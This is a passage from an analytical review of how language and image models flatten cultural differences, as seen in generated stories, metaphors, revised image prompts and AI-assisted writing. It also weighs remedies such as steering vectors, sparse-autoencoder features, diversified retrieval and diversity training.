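| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 2.99 | 3.76 | 4.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 1.61 | 2.06 | 2.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.93 | 1.25 | 1.41 |
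| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 2.18 | 2.82 | 3.79 |

Masking the markers made stories for different countries more similar in all five models, as expected if the markers fill slots in shared sentences. Stories for the same country were still somewhat more alike than stories for different countries, so some national difference remained, but the gap was modest. For GPT-4o mini, two masked stories for different countries shared 83 per cent as much text as two for the same country.

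The comparison with random masking is less informative than it looks. Random masking cut the similarity between countries by 41 to 57 per cent but hardly changed it within a country, except in two of the models, where it rose. This is probably because the researchers masked one set of random words in all the Indian stories and a different set in all the Chinese ones. If "market" is masked only in the Indian stories, a phrase containing it no longer matches the same phrase in the Chinese stories, however similar the plots are.

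Shared phrases are also only indirect evidence of a shared plot. Bhatt and colleagues found the phrase "there lived a young boy named", followed by a name, in stories for all 193 nationalities, but very different stories could follow a stock opening like this. They also found that the hero "became a role model" in stories for 192 nationalities, which is better evidence because it describes an outcome. Even so, about 98 per cent of the four-word sequences in two masked GPT-4o mini stories differ. The stories could have the same plot in different words or have different plots, and this measure can't distinguish between these possibilities. Children's stories with a moral are also a formulaic genre, and the study has no human-written ones to show how much repetition is normal.

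### How offensive are the markers?

Bhatt and colleagues also compared the markers with SeeGULL, a dataset of national stereotypes. People from the regions concerned had judged whether each entry was a stereotype, and raters had scored its offensiveness from −1 (not offensive) to 5. For 61 countries, the markers included at least one listed stereotype. These stereotypes were neutral or inoffensive on average for 42 of the countries and offensive for the other 19, which were mostly in Africa and West Asia.

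The abstract describes the markers of those 19 countries as offensive on average, but this average covers only the markers that match an entry in SeeGULL, which are never more than 2 per cent of a country's markers. Many of the averages may depend on a single word. The ten highest scores for GPT-4o mini are all multiples of one third, as they would be if three raters had scored one word. The matched markers include "violent" for Syria and "beggar" for Bangladesh. The method ignores context, so a story whose hero is kind to a beggar would count the same as one that presents a nation as beggars.

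Human readers can judge context better. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes TALES, a study in which 108 people from 71 regions of India annotated 540 generated stories. They found at least one cultural misrepresentation in 88 per cent of the stories. Misrepresentations were more common in stories for less prominent regions and in languages with less training data. The models often gave the relevant facts correctly when asked directly, but did not apply them reliably in stories.

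### One plot for 236 countries

Reading the stories is a more direct way to find a shared plot than counting phrases. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) used GPT-4o mini to generate 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed for each country. They included "potential" because without it the model often summarised existing novels.

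In the usual plot, the main character lives in a small town or village or returns there from the city. The community is losing touch with its traditions or is under threat from a developer or bad weather. The hero brings people together, often by organising a festival, and the community recovers. In a story for Ghana, for example, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the hero teaches them traditional dances. Some heroes in the Indian stories leave their village to get an education, but many come back.

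The Norwegian stories add fjords, heroines called Freya or Astrid, and a forest spirit that warns of an imbalance with nature. Twenty of the 50 are titled "The Whispering Pines". Rettberg and Wigers point out that the best-known Norwegian folktales have nearly the opposite plot. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

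Some differences between countries are more than superficial. The American stories have no supernatural elements, and 23 of the 50 have titles beginning "The Last Train". Olive trees and community events appear in both the Palestinian and Israeli stories, but the plots differ. The Palestinian stories often involve soldiers and an unresolved conflict, while the opponent in the Israeli ones is more often a developer or a few masked vandals. Themes can also vary with culture in a stereotyped way. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that generated children's stories dwell more on heritage and family when the child is not Western.

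Rettberg and Wigers read the stories for four countries closely and sampled many others, but they didn't count how many of the 11,800 follow the plot. They also used only one model and one prompt, and they ask whether the prompt caused the similarity. The prompt specifies only a length and a nationality, so a story about national heritage is a reasonable response. The stories that Bhatt and colleagues collected cover 125 topics and four other models, so sameness in general is less likely to be a quirk of one model or prompt. But those stories don't show that the other models use this particular plot.

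Human stories can be formulaic too. Rettberg and Wigers compare the American plot with the Hallmark Channel's romantic television films. They cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 of these films, 40 per cent of which had a heroine returning to her home town. The model may have learned the plot from stories like these, but it seems odd that it uses a version of the same plot for Ghana and Norway.

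### One metaphor for death

Metaphors repeat in a different way. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write 600 metaphors about time, death, success, family and freedom. Each prompt paired one of these topics with the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no country, and they ran each one 20 times. The prompts asked for a "culturally grounded" metaphor and told the model to avoid tourist clichés and shallow stereotypes.

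For death in India, 17 of the 20 answers used the same image, a clay pot that shatters so that the air inside rejoins the sky. The image comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. For death in China, most answers described a fallen leaf returning to its roots, after an old Chinese idiom. The average embedding distance between answers, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.066 for India and 0.076 for China, compared with 0.228 for freedom with no country named. The model's Indian metaphors for success were more varied, ranging from stepwells to hand-woven cloth and musical training.

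These metaphors show nearly the opposite pattern to the stories. The clay pot and the leaf are different images with local roots, not one shared idea with national names attached. Variety is lost within the country, where one saying from one tradition represents how more than a billion people might speak of death. Someone who compared only countries with each other would miss this, and could even count it as success because it makes the countries easy to tell apart.

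The instruction to avoid clichés didn't prevent the repetition. The researchers didn't run the prompt without that instruction, so it's unknown whether it had any effect. The words "culturally grounded" may have encouraged the model to choose the most recognisable saying. The study also had no human comparison group, so it's unknown how many of 20 Indian writers would have thought of the clay pot.

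Chang and colleagues also argue that the model treats an American outlook as the default. They tested whether the metaphors it wrote when no country was specified were closer to its American metaphors than to those for each of the other countries. Of the 20 comparisons, six were significantly closer to the American metaphors, two were significantly closer to the other country's (Japan's for success and Brazil's for freedom), and 12 showed no significant difference. This is some evidence of an American default for time and death, but not for family or success.

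### Prompts that change on the way to the image

In some image generators, the national symbols come from text the user didn't write. Commercial systems often use a language model to expand the prompt before sending it to the image model. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examined this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. Web interfaces don't show the revised prompt, but the researchers could retrieve it through the APIs.

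One study used 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and submitted each without a country and in 31 combinations of country and language. One measure, markedness, is the embedding distance between the revised prompt for a country and the revised prompt without one. Markedness was lowest for the United States (0.21 to 0.31, depending on the system), followed by Britain, and highest for Finland with Finnish prompts (up to 0.47). The American and British prompts were in English, like the baseline, so language may account for part of the gap.

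Another measure, flattening, concerns the words that the revision adds. It is the average of two shares:

Flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to the country. Spread is the share of the 280 prompts that gain at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words. The Swiss and Nordic versions scored highest. Only 15 to 22 per cent of their added vocabulary was distinctive, but words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in 77 to 96 per cent of the prompts, including prompts about politics and advertising. The Egyptian prompts gained pyramids and sphinxes, and the Mexican ones gained sombreros and cacti.

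The ranking depends on how the formula combines prevalence and spread. Urman and colleagues say that only high values on both indicate flattening, but an ordinary average lets a high value on one make up for a low value on the other. A country with 20 per cent prevalence and 90 per cent spread gets 0.55, while one with 50 per cent on both gets 0.50. A geometric mean would reverse the order, giving 0.42 and 0.50. Spread is easier to interpret on its own, since snow in nearly every picture of Finland is a problem even if the other added words vary widely.

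To test whether these words change the pictures, the researchers gave the original and revised prompts to SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev, two image models that don't revise prompts themselves. A vision model then described the images. The test covered the United States, Britain, Australia and India, all in English. The average flattening of the descriptions rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 with Flux. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of Britain, only with the revised prompts. For India, the image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, and the revised prompts added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

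The revision step is thus one cause of the stereotypes, but not the only one. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, found that the language of a prompt can have a similar effect. They asked seven image models for pictures of people from 171 cultures, with prompts in 14 languages. Their score subtracts an image's similarity to the average picture for the prompt's language from its similarity to the average picture for the culture named in it:

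Score = similarity to the culture's average image − similarity to the language's average image

When a Finnish prompt asks for a German person, the image should look like other pictures of Germans, which would give a positive score. The mean score was slightly negative (−0.007 to −0.048) for six of the seven models, all except the multilingual AltDiffusion. Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, and with one Stable Diffusion model more than 68 per cent of the images contained trees.

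Holtermann and colleagues also found that all but one model had a "strong" tendency to follow the language in at least two languages. The negative averages are better evidence, because they define "strong" as being in the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so about a quarter had to qualify.

### AI suggestions and people's own writing

The same pattern can appear when people write with a model's suggestions. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in one country since birth. Each wrote at least 50 words in English on a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random,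 saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept or ignore.

The researchers compared the essays' embeddings, and trained classifiers to tell Indian from American writers.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American essays | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Classifier accuracy, all four tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

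The result for the emails is the most striking. Always answering "Indian" would have been right for about 55 per cent of the writers with AI, so the classifier had few cues left for telling the writers apart. The emails contained no national dishes or festivals to leave out, which suggests that the style had changed as well as the content.

Greater similarity between Indian and American essays doesn't show which group's writing changed, so Agarwal and colleagues compared essays written with AI in one country with essays written without it in the other. The suggestions moved Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to that of unassisted Americans, and Americans' writing 0.12 closer to that of unassisted Indians. Both effects are small. Suggested text made up 53 per cent of the Indians' essays and 42 per cent of the Americans', so some of the difference between the two effects may come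 from Indians' heavier use of the suggestions rather than from the suggestions being American in style.

The suggestions did lean that way, however. The first food that GPT-4o offered was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Indians mostly ignored these suggestions, and the share who wrote about Christmas was almost the same with AI (5 of 36) as without it (3 of 24). Sushi appeared in three essays written with AI and none written without it. How people described Indian subjects changed more clearly. One unassisted essay on Diwali mentions worshipping the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and cows, while one written with AI mentions family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". An unassisted essay on biryani describes the Malabar style and its accompaniments, while one written with AI mentions "rich flavors and spices".

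As in the recipe studies, the statistical tests make the results look more certain than they are, because the 6,960 pairs of essays come from only 118 people. Essays in all four groups were similar in length, so length is unlikely to explain the rise in similarity.

### Which studies can show too much divergence?

Only a study with human work on the same task as a baseline can show that a model's texts diverge too much.

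| Study | Human baseline | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | None | Sameness across countries |
| Rettberg and Wigers | Informal comparison with folktales and films | Sameness across countries |
| Chang and colleagues | None | Sameness within a country |
| Urman and colleagues | None | Symbols added by prompt revision |
| Holtermann and colleagues | None; people only labelled images | Effect of the prompt's language |
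| Agarwal and colleagues | 53 people writing without AI | Convergence between two groups of writers |
| *Cultural Authenticity* | Survey answers from nine countries | Differences in emphasis |

None of these studies repeats the recipe comparison with another kind of creative work. Agarwal and colleagues come closest, but they report only how similar the essays were within each group and between the two countries. They could also have tested whether the essays Indian participants wrote with AI differed more from unassisted Indian essays than the unassisted essays differed from one another.

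*Cultural Authenticity* compares three models' descriptions of nine countries with survey answers from people there, using 11 categories such as cuisine and architecture. On average, architecture and physical spaces made up 45 per cent of what people mentioned, while the models gave all the categories roughly equal attention. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched people's priorities less closely as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show this pattern.

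Length could explain much of the models' evenness. People gave short answers and the models wrote long ones, but the researchers recorded only whether each category appeared, and a long text will mention most categories. The paper also reports that the three models' errors correlate at about 0.97 and attributes this to a shared bias in training. But each error is the model's figure minus the same human figure, so if all three models cover the categories evenly, their errors will be nearly identical for that reason alone.

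The best comparisons of human and generated stories measure quality and surprise rather than culture. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* reports that human stories are consistently more original and surprising than generated ones, and cites a 2025 study in which people wrote more surprising endings and readers preferred them. Those studies tested older models. Their result need not contradict the recipe study, where models scored higher than human cooks on both Surprise metrics, because those metrics count unusual combinations of words. A story can contain many such combinations and still end as the reader expected, for example with a village festival.

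## What steers cultural adaptation better than a keyword?

If a model writes a poor Jamaican version of a couscous recipe because it never learned how people in Jamaica cook, it needs more Jamaican recipes, either in its training data or in the prompt. If it did learn this but still writes a generic one, a better request or a change to its internal calculations might be enough.

Models sometimes contain cultural knowledge that appears in their answers only when the prompt names the country. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. In the recipe study, however, most prompts already named the country, and the results were still poor.

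### Decoding the middle layers

A language model processes text in layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the model's internal state, a long list of numbers for each word or word fragment. A final step converts the last layer's state into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies this step to the state at an intermediate layer to show which words the model would predict if processing stopped there.

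Carichon and colleagues compared foreign and domestic versions of recipes by feeding them back into the models and applying the logit lens. They decoded the embedding layer (where processing starts), the middle layer, and the last three layers.

In the early and middle layers, the gap between foreign and domestic versions was small on Difference, New Surprise and Divergent Surprise. It widened in the later layers, mainly for the human recipes. Newness hardly changed across layers, and the gap on Uniqueness switched between positive and negative without a clear pattern. Carichon and colleagues conclude that models lose cultural differences in the middle layers and only partly restore them before writing.

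The logit lens is a weak basis for that conclusion because it applies the model's final step, which training fits to the last layer, to earlier layers too. It may therefore miss information that a middle layer holds in another form. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, looked for such information with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a layer's internal states. They gave Gemma 2 9B short statements about the customs of 22 countries, with the country names removed, and trained a probe for each layer to identify the country. The best probe reached an F1 score of 53 per cent, and every layer's probe scored above 30 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for guessing.

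The middle layers of that model therefore contain a good deal of information about countries. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the models and texts differ and a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it when it writes. But "lost" seems too strong for differences that a simple classifier can still find.

The lens test also examined models while they read finished recipes, rather than while they worked out what to write. If a model's Jamaican and Moroccan recipes are similar, the gap between them will be small when the model reads them. The smaller gap for generated recipes may therefore only repeat the earlier finding about the texts without explaining it. The larger gap for human recipes is more informative because it shows that the same models detect national differences when a text contains them.

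### Confused cultures and suppressed answers

Other studies of models' internal states disagree about where cultural knowledge is lost. *CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) traced how models answer questions about everyday culture and found that they regularly settle first on the subject of the question, then on the culture, and finally on an answer. Asked about breakfast in Tunisia, for example, a model would get to food before Tunisia. The models settled on less-represented cultures later and confused them with others more often.

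Carichon and colleagues cite *Entangled in Representations*, an earlier version of this paper, to support the idea that models flatten cultural information towards a dominant culture. That idea fits their own finding that models replace Tunisia with Morocco, though Yu and colleagues studied questions with definite answers rather than recipes.

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tests 18 open models with questions about mythology and reaches a different diagnosis. It locates the bias at decoding, where a model may fail to produce an answer that its internal state contains. The paper suggests that the two results differ because they come from different questions and measurements, and that both problems can occur in the same model.

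Steering a model towards Tunisia could bring out an answer that it was suppressing, but it might produce more Moroccan food if the model has mixed Tunisia up with Morocco.

### What naming the country gains and costs

Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much an explicit cultural prompt helps. Each question, such as whether the user's name was more likely to be Bill or Sergey, had one American answer and one local answer. They compared questions in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali that named no country with English questions that began with a statement such as "I live in Turkey".

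Naming the country raised the share of local answers by 35 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 points for the larger Gemma 2 27B. The largest gain was 68 points, for the multilingual model Aya 8B in Bengali. Even a single word such as "baklava" or "lira" at the start of the prompt produced much of the gain from naming the country. Some of the questions have no right answer without a country, though. GPT-4o declined to answer 64 per cent of the questions about the user's city when the prompt gave no country.

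The researchers tested the effect on open-ended writing with 24 requests, including a recipe for a local dish and a story about a boy and his kite. They generated 30 answers to each, with and without naming the country. Naming it made the answers more alike in all five models. For Gemma 2 9B, the average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368. For GPT-4o, it rose only from 0.317 to 0.324, within the margin of error.

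Stories for a reader in Turkey should have more in common than stories for a reader anywhere, so some loss of variety is part of what the user asked for. The test doesn't distinguish this from sameness that matters more, such as 30 stories about the same grandmother making the same tea.

These gains also come mostly from questions where the model chooses between two answers. A model may be able to pick rakı over whiskey as the more likely drink in Turkey without being able to adapt a couscous recipe as a Turkish cook would. That would explain why naming a country can work so well on the questions but still leave the recipes poorly adapted.

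### Building a steering vector

A steering vector produces some of the effect of naming the country without changing the prompt. Veselovsky and colleagues ran pairs of prompts through Gemma 2 9B, identical except that one of each pair named the country. They averaged the internal states for each group at one layer and subtracted:

v = average state with the country − average state without it

While the model writes its answer, they add this vector to its internal state at the same layer:

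new state = old state + α × v

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose a model's state has only two numbers, and their average is (3, 1) with Turkey in the prompt and (1, 1) without it. The vector is the difference, (2, 0). If α is 2, steering adds (4, 0), so a state of (0, 5) becomes (4, 5). This moves the first number in the Turkish direction and leaves the second unchanged.

To choose a layer, the researchers used activation patching, which copies the internal state from one prompt into the model's processing of another. When the copied state came from a prompt with a cultural cue, the answer changed to the local one mainly between layers 23 and 30 of the model's 42. Carichon and colleagues decoded no layers between the middle and the last three. If the larger Gemma 2 in their study works similarly, they skipped the layers where most of the cultural adjustment happens.

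The table compares steering against naming the country for Gemma 2 9B. The figures are averages of the results for five countries, including the United States. GPT-4o scored the open-ended answers for stereotyping and for faithfulness to the culture, and higher scores mean more of each.

| | No country named | Country named | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local answers, two options | 59% | 89% | 73% |
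| Local answers, five options | 29% | 87% | 54% |
| Average similarity of open-ended answers | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Stereotype score | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Steering increased local answers by a little under half as much as naming the country did, with almost no loss of variety. When a question has only two options, a vector could do well just by pushing the model away from the American answer. That isn't enough in the five-option test, where each option comes from a different culture. Steering still helped there, though hardly at all for France (from 23 to 31 per cent). The researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the best results on these questions, so the accuracy figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

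A vector built only from questions about names also raised the share of local answers to questions about cities from 43 to 67 per cent, so it can't be just a list of typical names.

The stereotype and faithfulness scores are less convincing. Bengali accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in faithfulness, and the American texts account for about two thirds of the reduction in stereotypes. In French, steering made the answers more stereotypical than naming the country did, and in Turkish it made them less faithful. Nobody from these countries judged the texts.

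The printed examples include some familiar errors, and the vector seems to have steered the model to the right region more reliably than to the right country. Asked for a local dish, the model steered towards Turkey gave a recipe for muhammara, which it described as a Syrian dip, and the model steered towards Russia gave one for Ukrainian borscht. Asked for a traditional dance, the model steered towards Bangladesh described one from Tamil Nadu in southern India.

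### Steering with cultural features

Khanuja and colleagues built their vectors from features that people can inspect. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features from a list of thousands. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as tea or British politics. The method has four steps:

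1. The researchers collected 4,334 statements about the customs of 22 countries, about half from an existing dataset and half written by GPT-4.1.
2. They calculated the mutual information between each feature and the country, which measures how much the feature's activity reveals about which country a statement describes. A breakfast feature that is equally active for every country scores zero, while a baseball feature that is active mainly for the United States scores high.
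3. For each country, they averaged the activity of the most informative features and subtracted the average for the other countries.
4. They converted the result back into a direction in the model's internal state and added it while the model wrote.

Some of the features reflect real cultural groupings. One for olives and olive oil is active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, and one for tea is active for 18 of the 22 countries. Others reflect what people write about a country in English. The features most distinctive of Russia concern sanctions and international relations, which would help little in adapting a recipe.

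The researchers took the open-ended requests used by Veselovsky and colleagues and compared steered texts with texts from a prompt that began "I am from" and named the country. Two AI judges scored cultural faithfulness and rarity, meaning how little known the cultural details were. If the judges disagreed, the comparison counted as a tie. With Gemma 2 9B, steering without naming the country won 48 per cent of the comparisons on faithfulness, tied 28 per cent and lost 24 per cent. On rarity it won 53 per cent, tied 30 per cent and lost 17 per cent. Steering combined with naming the country won 55 per cent on faithfulness and 59 per cent on rarity against naming the country alone.

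The results varied greatly by country. These are the faithfulness results for steering alone, out of 25 comparisons each:

| Country | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 17 | 6 | 2 |
| Greece | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| Mexico | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| South Korea | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| India | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| England | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| United States | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Russia | 10 | 5 | 10 |
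| Canada | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Israel | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Egypt | 5 | 9 | 11 |

Khanuja and colleagues think the large gains for countries such as Thailand suggest that the model had relevant knowledge but didn't use it by default. For Egypt, the result changed to 13 wins, 7 ties and 5 losses when they named the country as well as steering the model. They suggest that the vector contained relevant knowledge but didn't identify the country clearly enough on its own. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, gained less. On rarity, for instance, it won 37 per cent of comparisons and lost 29 per cent.

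The comparison favours steering, however. For each country, the researchers tried up to four strengths and chose the weakest one that scored higher than the prompt naming the country, provided the text stayed fluent. They therefore gave steering several attempts to beat a single, very short prompt. A prompt asking for accurate and little-known details of life in Thailand would have been harder to beat.

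The AI judges may also reward the heavy use of cultural markers that makes stories formulaic. When asked to review an imaginary gadget for an Indian user, the model given the country invented a chai machine, and the review scored 7 out of 10 for faithfulness. With steering added, the model wrote about a divine flute from the house of Lord Krishna and the score rose to 8, even though a flute isn't really a gadget. In an Egyptian story, the same combination produced a hero called Ka-Ra with a kite covered in hieroglyphs. That story scored 6, while one about a boy called Youssef scored 5, though Egyptian readers might well rate the Youssef story higher.

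Steering also cannot easily change one cultural trait alone when traits are linked inside the model. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) shifted models' values without retraining them, but some models were hard to shift, and moving one value tended to move others. The pattern resembled correlations in surveys of people, so some of the links may be accurate. Both kinds of steering require access to a model's internal state, so people who use a closed model through its developer's service cannot use them.

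### Retrieving real recipes

Retrieval can supply knowledge the model lacks. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model writes. For a Jamaican couscous, the system could find recipes by cooks in Jamaica. The model could then use their seasoning and methods even if it hadn't learned them in training.

Hu and colleagues tested this in their work on adapting Latin American recipes for Spain, and ordinary retrieval did badly. They trace the repetition to four causes and designed a remedy for each in a system called CARRIAGE:

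- A search based on the original recipe misses dishes that have different names or ingredients in Spain. CARRIAGE also searches with rewritten titles, including ones adapted for Spanish readers.
- The search ranks recipes only by relevance, so the top results are often nearly the same dish. CARRIAGE also penalises recipes that resemble those it has already chosen or its own earlier answers.
- The same request returns the same recipes each time, and models tend to use the same parts of them. CARRIAGE shows the model a different subset for each answer.
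- The model doesn't know what it wrote before. CARRIAGE shows it the earlier adaptations and asks it to avoid repeating them.

The second remedy uses this score:

Score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to a chosen recipe or earlier answer

Suppose λ is 0.6. A recipe with a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 to one already chosen scores 0.54 − 0.32 = 0.22. A recipe with a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.42 − 0.08 = 0.34, so it is chosen next despite being less relevant.

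The table shows the main results. Semantic diversity is based on embeddings, CultureScore estimates how Spanish a recipe is, and preservation measures how similar it is to the original.

| | Ingredient diversity | Semantic diversity | CultureScore | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 0.667 | 0.232 | 0.451 | 0.404 |
| Llama with ordinary retrieval | 0.748 | 0.155 | 0.383 | 0.551 |
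| Llama with more varied retrieval | 0.748 | 0.164 | 0.393 | 0.545 |
| Llama with CARRIAGE | 0.739 | 0.269 | 0.463 | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5 7B alone | 0.531 | 0.247 | 0.404 | 0.439 |
| Qwen with CARRIAGE | 0.676 | 0.303 | 0.590 | 0.342 |

With ordinary retrieval, Llama's adaptations became less Spanish, even though the prompt contained real Spanish recipes. They also stayed much closer to the original Latin American recipes, so the model probably kept most of each one and made little use of the Spanish examples. Their ingredients became more varied, an exception to the paper's general claim that retrieval reduced diversity.

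Retrieving more varied recipes barely helped by itself. It raised the semantic diversity of the retrieved recipes from 0.462 to 0.527, but the diversity of Llama's adaptations stayed near 0.16. Most of CARRIAGE's gain therefore probably comes from changing the examples between answers and showing the model what it has already written. Similarly, in the idea-generation experiments, planning different directions worked better than a general request to stand out.

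CARRIAGE improved Llama on every measure in the table. With Qwen it produced a much larger gain in CultureScore but preserved less of the original dish, so it didn't remove the conflict between adapting a dish and keeping it recognisable. The test covers only Spanish-language recipes, which are plentiful. A system for Jamaican or Algerian cooking would depend on finding enough recipes by people who cook in those countries.

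### Recombining recipes

Mizrahi's DishCover system uses an algorithm rather than the language model for the main creative step. GPT-4o first converts existing recipes into trees, with ingredients as the leaves and cooking actions as the branching points. The algorithm then finds the smallest set of changes that would turn one tree into another, such as a lasagne into a chocolate pie. Stopping at different points along the way produces different mixtures of the two, such as a chocolate lasagne with basil or a chocolate lasagne in a pie crust.

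The system removes ingredients that clash with several others, judging by how many flavour molecules they share. It then ranks the remaining recipes by how rarely their elements occur together:

Rarity of B alongside A = log(recipes with A / recipes with both A and B)

If 100 recipes contain couscous and 50 of them also contain onion, onion scores log 2. If only two of them contain yuzu, yuzu scores log 50. The highest-ranked trees go back to GPT-4o, which writes them up as ordinary recipes and corrects the quantities.

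The experts found DishCover's recipes more novel than GPT-4o's and judged most of them coherent, though GPT-4o's recipes scored higher on appropriateness and coherence when the task was open-ended. DishCover produces the novelty that the keyword "novel" did not reliably produce, but its ranking does not favour recipes that suit a particular country. Rewarding rare combinations could work against cultural fit, because the combinations that define a cuisine are usually common within it.

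The trees could still help with adaptation because they include cooking steps as well as ingredients. A system could combine a Moroccan couscous with a Jamaican dish and rank the mixtures by how well they keep the core of one and follow the methods of the other. That might avoid recipes that swap lamb for saltfish without changing the cooking time. Mizrahi didn't test this.

### Where sameness begins

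Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that models' sameness begins before they are trained on human preferences. They took four open models at successive stages of training and generated 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions. After instruction tuning alone, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most questions. Training on preferences and further reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. Developers may therefore need to look for a remedy earlier than preference training.

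They then tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, before any instruction tuning, on about a thousand examples. These included 30 metaphors, but none about the five test topics, which included time and doubt. The tuned model still used one image more than any other for most topics, so this pattern must have come from its earlier training on general text. Adding one example with the most common image made that image more common still, at 48 to 92 per cent of answers. Adding one with an implausible image, such as time as a sandwich, had no such effect, and 48 per cent of the metaphors for time still used a river.

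Prompting could bring out the same habits without tuning. When the researchers asked base models to complete a metaphor about time, the images varied and included a rubber band and a worm. After they added "Sure! Happy to help." to the start of the prompt, 87 per cent of Llama's answers compared time to a river, and 85 per cent of those from another model, OLMo 3, compared it to a thief.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning reveals and strengthens sameness but doesn't introduce it. The claim that tuning doesn't introduce sameness needs some qualification, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it to the model, and commercial tuning data is far larger and may repeat some patterns many times. Even if the preferences existed before tuning, it still matters to users because it keeps the model in the helpful-assistant style that brings them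 out.

Although the study doesn't test culture, its method could show whether a base model already tends to use the clay pot as a metaphor for death in India or whether that tendency emerges later. If the base model can also produce other Indian images, a different prompt or a little tuning might recover them. Otherwise, the developer would need more Indian writing in the original training data.

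### Does training for diversity help?

In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) trained instruction-tuned models to recover some of the variety of base models. They first had a base model and its instruction-tuned version write texts together. The base model wrote where the next word was uncertain, and the tuned version wrote the predictable words and punctuation. They then marked the base model's passages and trained the tuned model on 12,000 of these texts. It learned to insert the markers itself and to write more freely between them, so users need only one model.

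They also measured how much plots differ, using a method that would be useful for studying national versions of stories. An AI judge replaces names and places with neutral labels, represents each plot as a network of characters and events, and estimates how many changes would turn one network into another. Replacing Mark in Chicago with Biren in Bangalore would not raise this estimate unless the events changed too.

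Plots became more varied in all five models tested, and the score for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.37 to 0.55. Human raters found the new texts more creative than those of the ordinary tuned models in 70 per cent of comparisons. The quality ratings were more mixed, although the paper describes the gain as coming without a loss of quality. Coherence and relevance to the prompt fell in every model, in some cases by more than half a point out of 5. A separate measure of writing quality improved in four models and fell in the largest, Qwen3 32B.

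Sahu and colleagues trained and tested for variety, not cultural fit. Their method could help when a model writes the same village festival plot for every country, but the new plots might have no more connection with Norway or Ghana than the old one. The drop in relevance is a particular concern here because a model that follows the prompt less closely may also make less use of the country named in it.

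### Comparing the methods

None of these studies tested whether its method makes recipes change more for distant countries than for near ones, the pattern that models failed to match in the recipe study. The studies also used different tasks and baselines, so the table shows the direction of each effect but doesn't rank the methods.

| Method | Cultural fit | Output diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
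| Naming the country (Veselovsky and colleagues) | Many more local answers, but more stereotypes | Slightly lower | Not measured |
| Steering vector (Veselovsky and colleagues) | More local answers, but fewer than from naming the country | Almost unchanged | Not measured |
| Cultural features (Khanuja and colleagues) | Better than naming the country in most countries reported, according to AI judges | Not measured | Fluency used only to rule out settings |
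| Ordinary retrieval, with Llama (Hu and colleagues) | Lower | Lower in wording and meaning, higher in ingredients | Original better preserved; cooking not tested |
| CARRIAGE (Hu and colleagues) | Higher | Higher | Original better preserved with Llama, less with Qwen; cooking not tested |
| DishCover (Mizrahi) | Not measured | Higher than GPT-4o | Mostly coherent, but below GPT-4o on the open-ended task |
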